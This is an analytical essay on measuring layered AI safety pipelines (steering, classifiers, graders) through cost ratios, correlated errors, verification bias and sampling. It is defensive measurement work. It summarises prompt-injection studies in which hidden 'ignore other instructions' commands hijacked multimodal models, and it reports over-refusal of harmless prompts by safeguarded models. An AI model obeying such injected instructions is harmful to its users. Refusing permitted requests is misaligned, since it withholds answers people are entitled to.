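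*Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a related measure, net benefit, which puts correct and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (correct flags − false alarms ÷ cost ratio) ÷ number of cases

Vickers and colleagues give the example of 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have an aggressive cancer. Biopsying all of them finds all 25 cancers, but 75 of the biopsies are unnecessary. A new blood marker would reduce the unnecessary biopsies to 50 but miss three cancers. If a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer, a missed cancer counts as nine unnecessary biopsies. The net benefit is then 16.7% for biopsying everyone and 16.4% with the marker, so using the marker is slightly worse. It avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses three cancers, which is worthwhile only if a missed cancer counts as fewer than about eight unnecessary biopsies.

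Net benefit is measured in leaks prevented with no added false alarms. At a cost ratio of 100, adding the classifier to steering gives a net benefit of 170 per million responses if their errors are independent, or 110 at a phi of 0.5. Adding steering to the classifier gives 30 if their errors are independent and minus 30 at a phi of 0.5.

### Retuning the stage already in place

A developer who wants fewer leaks can add a stage or change the threshold of the existing one. The fair comparison is therefore between the new pipeline and the best version of the old one. At a cost ratio of 100, the options for a service that already has a classifier are:

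| Safeguards | Leaks | Needless losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 100 | 999 | 10,999 |
| Strict classifier | 50 | 4,995 | 9,995 |
| Steering and standard classifier, independent errors | 20 | 5,989 | 7,989 |
| Steering and standard classifier, phi of 0.5 | 80 | 5,989 | 13,989 |

If errors are independent, steering appears to save 3,010 units compared with the standard classifier. Making the classifier strict would achieve a third of that saving without steering, so adding steering is worthwhile only if running it costs less than the remaining 2,006 units.

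With a phi of 0.5, the strict classifier alone has fewer leaks and fewer needless losses than the two stages together, so it is better at every cost ratio. The break-even figure of 250 in the earlier table is misleading here because it compares the pipeline with a classifier that hasn't been retuned. Making the pipeline's classifier strict as well wouldn't help at a cost ratio of 100, because steering would add 4,970 needless losses and would have to prevent all 50 remaining leaks to make up for them.

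Retuning is a much weaker alternative to adding a stage when the service starts with steering. Moving from medium to strong steering prevents 100 leaks but adds 14,985 needless losses, or about 150 per leak prevented. Adding the classifier instead results in 5.5 needless losses per leak prevented if errors are independent, and 8.3 if their phi is 0.5.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows how much the baseline matters in practice. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a question the developer writes. The paper tests two ways of using Jev to guard a small Qwen model, without steering, on 720 harmful and 250 safe prompts. The first design blocks prompts that score above a single threshold. The second blocks only the highest-scoring prompts, passes the lowest-scoring ones, and has Jev review Qwen's answers to the rest.

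| Design | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | Prompts needing a review of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check, original threshold | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Prompt check and answer review, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Prompt check, retuned | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Prompt check and answer review, retuned | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

At the original thresholds, the second design seems to greatly reduce refusals with a modest rise in harmful answers. Retuning the prompt check alone gives the same refusal rate with fewer harmful answers and no second stage. When both designs are retuned, the second is ahead again, but only by about five harmful prompts out of 720.

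Even that small advantage may come from choosing and testing the thresholds on the same prompts. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, both designs answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of safe ones. The best two-stage thresholds on the first 60% used no answer review. The test portion had only 100 safe prompts, so this doesn't prove that the review is useless.

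The same study shows why a break-even ratio from a test set needs adjusting for the base rate. At the original thresholds, the answer review blocked seven answers to harmful prompts and six to safe ones, less than one needless loss per leak avoided. But three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. At the running example's base rate, a review with the same error rates would prevent about 10 leaks per million responses and cause about 24,000 needless losses, or roughly 2,500 per leak avoided. The figure for ordinary traffic would be much lower, because the safe prompts in the test were alarming-sounding questions from XSTest. The leak count is also approximate. One of the researchers read 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were harmless.

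### A filter added after steering

*ARGUS*, published in December 2025, measured how much its final filter adds to steering. The filter is a probe that replaces hijacked answers with a refusal. The tests hid an attacker's instructions in images, videos and sound recordings. The system steers and filters only if a first probe detects a hidden instruction.

In the table, the three figures in each cell are for no defence, for detection and steering, and for detection, steering and the filter.

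| Input | Hidden instructions carried out | User's task done correctly under attack | Time added by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 25.1% / 4.3% / 0.1% | 30.9% / 46.4% / 46.3% | 3 ms |
| Video | 28.2% / 0.8% / 0.1% | 25.4% / 38.5% / 37.8% | 6 ms |
| Audio | 12.6% / 1.0% / 0.0% | 45.6% / 58.2% / 58.0% | 4 ms |

Each test had 1,000 samples, so on images the filter stopped 42 successful attacks and lost one correct answer. On audio it stopped ten attacks and lost two correct answers, and on video it stopped seven attacks and lost seven correct answers. Losing some of these answers may have been justified, since an answer could complete the user's task and also carry out the hidden instruction. The filter added no time, to the nearest millisecond.

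The paper suggests removing the filter where safety isn't critical, to preserve as many correct answers as possible. That could make sense for video, but for images it would mean accepting 42 hijacked answers for each correct answer saved, which is reasonable only if a hijacked answer does almost no harm.

These ratios come from inputs that all contained an attack. On clean inputs, the first probe made no mistakes, so the system never steered or filtered them and accuracy was the same as without a defence. But zero false alarms in 1,000 clean inputs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. Over a million requests, that could mean 3,000 unnecessary interventions, each of which might spoil the answer.

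Retuning the steering strength is also a possible alternative to adding the filter. The researchers had chosen the initial strength so that no hidden instruction succeeded on their validation set, yet 4.3% succeeded on the image test. Stronger steering might have stopped more of them but would probably have reduced accuracy. The paper has no test-set comparison of this option with the filter.

Every test attack used the same sentence telling the model to ignore other instructions, followed by a request to print ten random characters. The training attacks used other phrases and tasks, so the defence carries over to new wording. But nobody designed an attack to get past the two probes, and the filter could prevent far fewer leaks against someone who did.

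### Delay, severity and who bears the losses

The running cost should include delay, which is easy to leave out. *SoK* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate guardrails, measures delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it, and measures added memory the same way. One rival defence in the ARGUS tests used a second model to erase hidden instructions from images. It stopped every attack and preserved slightly more correct answers under attack than ARGUS did, but it took 12.9 seconds per image and almost ten minutes per video. If a developer considers a needless loss as bad as a minute's wait, using this defence on a million images has a running cost of about 215,000 needless losses, compared with 50 for ARGUS, which takes 3 milliseconds per image.

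The break-even rule can hide differences in severity between leaks. Suppose each of the 80 leaks that steering prevents is as bad as 20 needless losses. Together they are as bad as 1,600 needless losses, far fewer than the 4,990 that steering adds. If just one of the 80 is as bad as 10,000 needless losses, the total rises to 11,580 and steering is worth adding. When severity varies, the developer needs a separate cost ratio for each kind of leak and has to know which kinds the new stage prevents.

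Needless losses also vary in size, and they can fall heavily on a small group. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some queries on subjects such as cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said its safeguards were tuned conservatively and would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A user who still gets a useful answer from the weaker model loses less than one who is refused. But people who work on the screened subjects will trigger the safeguards far more often than the average user. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The break-even rule counts only total losses, so it gives the same result whether a thousand users each lose one answer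 or ten researchers each lose a hundred.

### When nobody agrees on the cost ratio

Developers, users and regulators may choose different cost ratios. Vickers and colleagues accept that the ratio is subjective and recommend calculating the result for every value a reasonable person might choose. In their example, a urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one cancer can imagine colleagues or patients setting that limit anywhere from 5 to 20. If one option is best across the whole range, nobody has to settle on a single ratio.

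For the invented service, with independent errors, no running costs and steering either off or at medium strength, the best choices are:

| Cost ratio | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | No safeguards |
| 0.4 to 7 | Lenient classifier alone |
| 7 to 62 | Standard classifier alone |
| 62 to 400 | Steering and standard classifier |
| Above 400 | Steering and strict classifier |

Someone who set the ratio at 100 would choose the same pipeline as someone who set it at 300, but would disagree about steering with someone who set it at 50. If phi might be as high as 0.5, they would do better to measure the shared errors before arguing about the ratio.

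A deeper objection is that some harms shouldn't be weighed against false alarms at all. If a leaked answer could help someone kill thousands of people, it seems wrong to ask how many spoiled homework answers would be equally bad. Many developers would rather set a firm limit on such leaks than use a cost ratio.

But any choice of threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if no one states it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a developer who adds steering to the standard classifier, but doesn't make the classifier strict, acts as if a leak were between 62 and 400 times as bad as a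 needless loss.

A firm limit also implies a judgment about how bad a leak is compared with a needless loss. If the limit is 20 leaks per million, lowering it to 10 would cause about 400 more needless losses for each leak prevented, and the developer has decided not to accept that. Closing the service is the only way to guarantee no leaks. That would prevent the last 20 leaks but lose about 993,000 good answers, so keeping the service open implies that a leak is less bad than about 50,000 needless losses.

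This reply shows that developers can't avoid trade-offs, but the weights they implicitly give to misses and false alarms may still be wrong or inconsistent. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from those derived from the model, and that people often don't follow expected-utility theory when they make choices. A developer who has never measured the error rates hasn't knowingly chosen any weights.

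For catastrophic harms, the number of leaks steering prevents may be harder to establish than the number of needless losses it adds. Suppose a developer considers a catastrophic leak as bad as 10 million needless losses. If steering prevents one such leak per billion responses, the benefit is equivalent to avoiding 10,000 needless losses per million responses, about twice the 4,990 that steering adds. If it prevents one per ten billion, the benefit is equivalent to avoiding only 1,000, and steering isn't worth adding. Ordinary tests are too small to distinguish these two rates.

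## How to measure a chained pipeline

A developer can get most of the rates in a pipeline calculation from one experiment by running the same requests with no safeguard, with steering only, with the classifier only and with both. Published error rates can't replace this experiment because they come from separate tests.

### Four arms on the same requests

If the classifier only blocks finished responses, the developer can cover all four arms by generating a steered and an unsteered answer to every request and running the classifier on both sets. A system that regenerates flagged answers has to run live in the arm with both safeguards, because the classifier also changes the text there.

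Suppose the test includes 1,000 requests that produce harm without safeguards. The results below match the earlier version of the running example in which the stages share errors and steering makes harmful answers harder to recognise.

| Arm | Harmful responses delivered |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 |
| Steering only | 200 |
| Classifier only | 100 |
| Both | 80 |

The first two arms give a steering failure rate of 20%. The first and third give a general miss rate of 10% for the classifier, and the second and fourth give a conditional miss rate of 40%.

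The developer can't tell from the four totals how many of the 60 leaks beyond the 20 expected under independence come from harder requests and how many from changes to the text. To separate them, the developer has to keep a record for each request and look up the classifier's verdicts on the unsteered answers to the 200 requests on which steering failed. Any misses among those answers beyond the expected 20 come from harder requests, and the rest of the 60 come from changes to the text.

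To measure needless losses, the developer runs harmless requests through the same arms. The unprotected model refuses some of them anyway, so only losses beyond that baseline count against the safeguards. The developer should also check the answers for harm, since steering can make them harmful. Safety results mean little without the results on harmless requests. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the setup with the best safety results on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of the matched harmless prompts.

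The no-safeguard arm also shows whether the blocked attacks would have succeeded. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave 800 attack prompts to Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of them, but most of those would have failed without it. The results with and without the probe had a phi correlation of 0.965.

A fixed list of prompts can't show how an attacker would adapt to the pipeline. Measuring that requires a separate attack on the assembled system. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the assembled system leaked more than the results from testing each part separately predicted.

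### Several responses per request

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models and collected 20 responses to each, at four levels of randomness. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label.

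For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time across all randomness settings, 98.7% with randomness turned off and 90.3% at the highest setting. Larsen recommends one response per prompt with no randomness, three at a low setting, more at higher settings and ten when pooling settings.

Turning off random sampling doesn't make a model's responses fully repeatable. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts that way and got a different response to 6.3% of them. They attribute this to tiny arithmetic differences that depend on which prompts the computer processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, they say, these differences can change which one the model picks.

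A pipeline calculation needs the average rate of harm rather than a majority verdict for each request. If 3 of 10 responses to a request are harmful, a majority vote labels the request safe, but users who send it will still get a harmful answer 30% of the time.

Randomness can also make useless steering look effective. Suppose 1,000 requests each produce harm half the time. A developer runs them once, keeps the 500 or so that produced harm, and reruns those with a steering method that does nothing. About 250 of the new answers are harmful, so steering appears to have a failure rate of only 50%. The developer can avoid this error by generating fresh unsteered answers to the chosen requests and comparing the steered answers with those.

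Collecting more responses to each request is no substitute for testing more requests, because responses to the same request resemble each other. In a statistical model of Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, differences between harmful requests accounted for 69% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. If responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5, ten responses to each of 50 requests carry about as much information as 91 independent cases (500 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

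### Verification bias

Measurements from a live pipeline undercount its misses, because nobody examines most of the responses that pass every stage. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, calculated the size of this effect for breast-cancer screening in which radiologists use MRI to look for cancers that a mammogram missed.

With their figures, mammography finds 690 of 1,000 cancers. MRI finds 220 of the remaining 310 and misses 90. Only 9 of those 90 are discovered, when a few women choose to have later procedures. The trial's researchers therefore know of only 229 cancers that mammography missed, so MRI's sensitivity for such cancers appears to be 96% when it is actually 71%. Its sensitivity for all cancers, including those that mammography finds, is 86%.

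The undiscovered cancers cause the inflation. Ringham and colleagues cite a trial in which both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers. Doctors found those 81 only because the trial had planned an extra follow-up period.

The same thing happens when a developer learns about leaks only from complaints. In the running example, 200 harmful responses get past steering. The classifier catches 120 of them and the other 80 leak. If users report a tenth of the leaks, the developer knows of 128 harmful responses, 8 of which the classifier missed. The conditional miss rate then appears to be 6% instead of 40%.

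Even if every case were found, the gap between 71% and 86% would remain, because cancers that mammography misses are also harder for MRI to detect. The right rate for a pipeline calculation is the second stage's detection rate among the first stage's misses. That rate would be wrong for a developer who planned to switch steering off or use the same classifier after a different steering method.

Fanshawe and colleagues describe the problem as missing cells in a table. A table of two test results and the true diagnosis has eight cells. If doctors verify the diagnosis only when at least one test is positive, the two cells for people who tested negative on both stay empty. Statistical models can estimate the missing counts, but only with an assumption that can't be tested with the data, for example that the two tests are equally strongly associated in sick and healthy people.

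### Shadow runs and random samples

To fill the missing cells, the developer can run the classifier in shadow on all traffic, including anything another stage would normally stop, and record its verdicts without acting on them. People can then label a random sample of the responses it didn't flag. The existing safeguards can stay on for users during the test, and the service can generate unsteered answers without sending them to anyone.

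A shadow run without the random sample isn't enough, because reviewing only the disagreements can't reveal dangerous calls that both systems passed. *Owner-Harm* (2026) ran a new checker for AI agents beside an existing set of rules, on 30,204 calls over more than 11 days. The two systems agreed 99.47% of the time. The new checker flagged 157 calls that the rules had passed, and wrongly blocked four others. A review of a sample of the 157 supported the new checker's verdicts, but the reviewer had built the checker and knew its verdicts.

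*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) added a random sample to an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Ash's developer. Ash has two safeguards for conversations about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot itself can offer crisis resources, and a separate classifier can display them. To look for cases where both had failed, the researchers used a language-model judge, which flagged 800 conversations, and clinicians reviewed those the classifier had missed. The clinicians confirmed a risk in 80, and in three of those the chatbot had offered no crisis resources either.

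The paper reports this as 3 out of 800, or 0.38%. But the 800 include false alarms and conversations that the classifier caught. The chatbot's miss rate on conversations the classifier missed is 3 out of 80, or 3.8%, which is ten times as high.

Clinicians had not seen the conversations that the judge missed, so Stamatis and colleagues also had them read 600 randomly chosen conversations without the automatic verdicts. Six involved a risk, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. The paper concludes that the failure rate is probably below 0.5% of all conversations. That limit is weak because only 1% of conversations involve a risk. Among those, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 46%.

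### How many cases to collect

Only harmful cases count toward the sample size when measuring the miss rate. If 2% of them get past both stages, a test with 500 harmful cases will produce about 10 misses, and the 95% confidence interval will run from roughly 1% to 4%. A test of this size can distinguish the running example with independent errors (2%) from the version with a phi of 0.5 (8%), but it can't distinguish 2% from 3%.

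Showing that a joint miss rate is very low takes thousands of harmful test cases. If the true rate were 0.1%, 3,000 cases would have a 5% chance of producing no joint misses, so a developer needs about 3,000 cases without one to claim a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A single joint miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. Even a pipeline with a true rate of 0.05% would usually fail the 3,000-case test, because it has a 78% chance of at least one joint miss.

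Phi is also unreliable when failures are rare. On Llama 2, where attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only about 15% of the time, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on 100 harmful requests. Phi between pairs of runs was 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. After two runs, they had only the 0.50 and would have drawn a different conclusion.

Random samples of production traffic contain too few harmful cases to measure misses. With both safeguards on and independent errors, the invented service has 20 leaks among about 998,800 unflagged responses, or one in 50,000. Finding 10 would mean labelling about 500,000 responses, which would take about four years of full-time work at a minute each. A sample of 10,000 has an 82% chance of containing no leaks. If the errors are correlated with a phi of 0.5, that chance is still 45%, so finding none is weak evidence about whether the stages share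 errors.

Stratified sampling uses the labels more efficiently. The developer divides the unflagged responses into groups by risk score, labels a larger share of the riskier groups, and weights each label by the number of responses it represents. Suppose 16 of the 20 leaks are among the 10,000 unflagged responses with the highest scores. By labelling half of that group, the developer would find about eight leaks, each representing two.

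If the developer labels another 5,000 responses, sampled from the remaining 988,800, the sample will probably contain no leaks. But finding none is compatible with almost 600 leaks in the whole group. If the sample does contain one, it represents 198 leaks and raises the estimated total from 16 to 214. Stratified sampling therefore works well for borderline misses and poorly for harmful responses that the classifier scored as perfectly safe. A risk score from a different kind of detector may move some of those responses into the high-risk group.

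*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this that Pinterest runs every day. Content with more views and higher risk scores is more likely to be sampled, but all content has some chance. The scores affect only the sampling and weights, not the labels, so inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

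The gains depend on the score used to choose cases. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) compared sampling methods on six datasets. In the best case they highlight, for a model that misread 1% of handwritten digits, 100 well-chosen labels were about as informative as 900 random ones. On a breast-cancer dataset, choosing cases by a badly matched score was slightly worse than random sampling, although combining the score with groups fixed the problem. Even with a ninefold gain, the invented service would need more than 50,000 labels to find 10 leaks.

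A more practical approach is to estimate the steering failure rate and the conditional miss rate from a large set of harmful requests, and the base rate and needless losses from production traffic. The leak formula then combines them. This works only if the harmful requests resemble those that users send, so some should come from the service's own traffic.

### Which stage gets the credit

When a pipeline refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the added safeguard or from the model's own training. *0%, 45%, or 99%*, published in August 2026, counts these separately for a text-reading guard placed in front of two open models. When the guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never runs. The researchers counted exact copies of that message as the guard's refusals and had a judge count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. They used 100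 prompts for each combination of model and attack.

| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in a real service, because an attacker wouldn't supply the plain version. Giving the guard that version cut the attacks' success rate from 25–48% to 1%, so testing the guard this way would greatly overstate its value. A test of an output classifier should likewise give it exactly the text it would receive in use.

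These shares show which part issued the refusals, not how much harm each part prevented. The guard acts first, so it is credited with blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. The running example has the same problem. With independent errors, the two safeguards together prevent 980 of 1,000 harmful responses. Crediting whichever acts first gives steering 800. Crediting the classifier with every harmful response it could catch alone gives it 900 and steering only 80.

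Counting fixed messages doesn't work for steering, because a steered refusal looks like any other refusal by the model. Comparing the four arms avoids this problem, because it measures what happens when each safeguard is missing. Removing the classifier adds 180 leaks, and removing steering adds 80. These figures don't need to add up to 980, because either safeguard alone would have prevented many of the same responses.

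### Errors in the grader

Every rate so far depends on a grader, human or automated, to decide which responses are harmful. An imperfect grader can hide joint misses, especially if it resembles the classifier. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 steered answers are harmful and the classifier misses 20. If the grader misses a random 10% of harmful answers, it finds about 180 of the 200 and 18 of the 20, so the measured conditional miss rate is still about 10%. If it misses the same 20 answers as the classifier, the measured rate is zero.

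Grader errors can also add false joint misses to the count. If the grader wrongly labels 2% of the 800 harmless steered answers as harmful, that adds 16 cases, and a good classifier will pass nearly all of them. If it passes all 16, the conditional miss rate appears to be 36 out of 216, or 17%.

When leaks are rare, the grader's false alarms far outnumber them, just as the classifier's false alarms can outnumber its correct flags. Among the invented service's unflagged responses, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would report about 1,000 false leaks and at most 20 real ones. Automatic grading makes huge samples possible, and Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations for their OpenAI study, but a person should check every apparent leak.

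When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent a grader the same text twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and another grader found 167 of those harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered the measured success rate of one attack by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without knowing the grader's verdicts or which safeguard had been active. The grader had flagged only 69% of the responses that the researcher considered harmful. Most of the 618 were difficult cases for the grader, so its recall on ordinary responses is probably higher. The researcher gave the same label both times to 115 of the 124 responses they saw twice.

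Errors in the reference labels also matter in medicine. In the stool-test example from Fanshawe and colleagues, one test appeared to catch 90% of cancers. Allowing for cancers missing from the hospital records lowered the estimate to about 82% (range 57% to 96%). That result depended partly on assumptions about how complete the records were.

Labellers tend to miss harmful responses when these are rare. In a field experiment, Epping and Caplin (2026, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*) reduced such misses by giving labellers feedback on a balanced mix of cases and asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A developer can do something similar by mixing known harmful responses into the labelling queue. Labellers also shouldn't see which arm a response came from or whether the classifier flagged it.

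### After an update

Updating any part of the pipeline makes some of the measurements out of date. A new model changes the text in every arm of the test and the activations, so the developer has to repeat the whole test, and a steering vector or probe built for the old model may no longer work. A new steering vector requires new steered answers, but the unsteered ones remain valid. The developer can run a new classifier on the stored answers from both sets without generating more, which is a good reason to keep them.

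Developers can do some of this work before release. Williams and colleagues used past ChatGPT traffic to simulate a new model's deployment and forecast how often it would misbehave. A developer could use the same method to compare a new model's steered and unsteered answers.

Traffic can change even when the pipeline doesn't. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes running a second classifier and watching for a lasting rise in how often the two disagree. The developer first measures their disagreement rate on harmless traffic, then sets the alarm above that level. This needs no labels, but an attack that fools both classifiers won't trigger the alarm. To respond to drift with few labels, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) suggests adjusting a small layer around the classifier first, and retraining the classifier only if that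 fails.

An apparent change may also come from the grader. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues rerun the grader on the same sample and have experts check the cases that affected the result most. A developer can keep a fixed set of responses with known labels and regrade it after every change. If the grades for that set have changed, the new results aren't comparable with the old ones.

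### What a report on a pipeline should state

- The exact versions of the model, steering method, classifier and grader, with the steering strength and the classifier's threshold.
- Where the harmful and harmless requests came from, how the developer chose them, and how many responses each one received at what level of randomness.
- The results of all four arms on the same requests, with the number of cases behind each rate and a confidence interval.
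- A full table of counts for harmful and harmless requests, showing whether steering failed and what the classifier decided about both the steered and the unsteered answer.
- The conditional miss rate, and how much of any excess over the general miss rate comes from harder requests and how much from changes to the text.
- Needless losses compared with the unprotected model, including answers that steering spoiled without refusing.
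- The leak rate of the assembled pipeline, and whether the attackers in the test could adapt to it.
- The base rate used to convert test results into expected leaks, the traffic it came from, and whether any safeguards were running at the time.
- How many unflagged responses people labelled, how they chose the sample, and the highest leak rate compatible with the result.
- The grader's own miss and false-alarm rates, how it differs from the classifier, and how the developer counted partial answers, responses it declined to judge and verdicts of "review".
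- The date of the test and the changes that would require another one.
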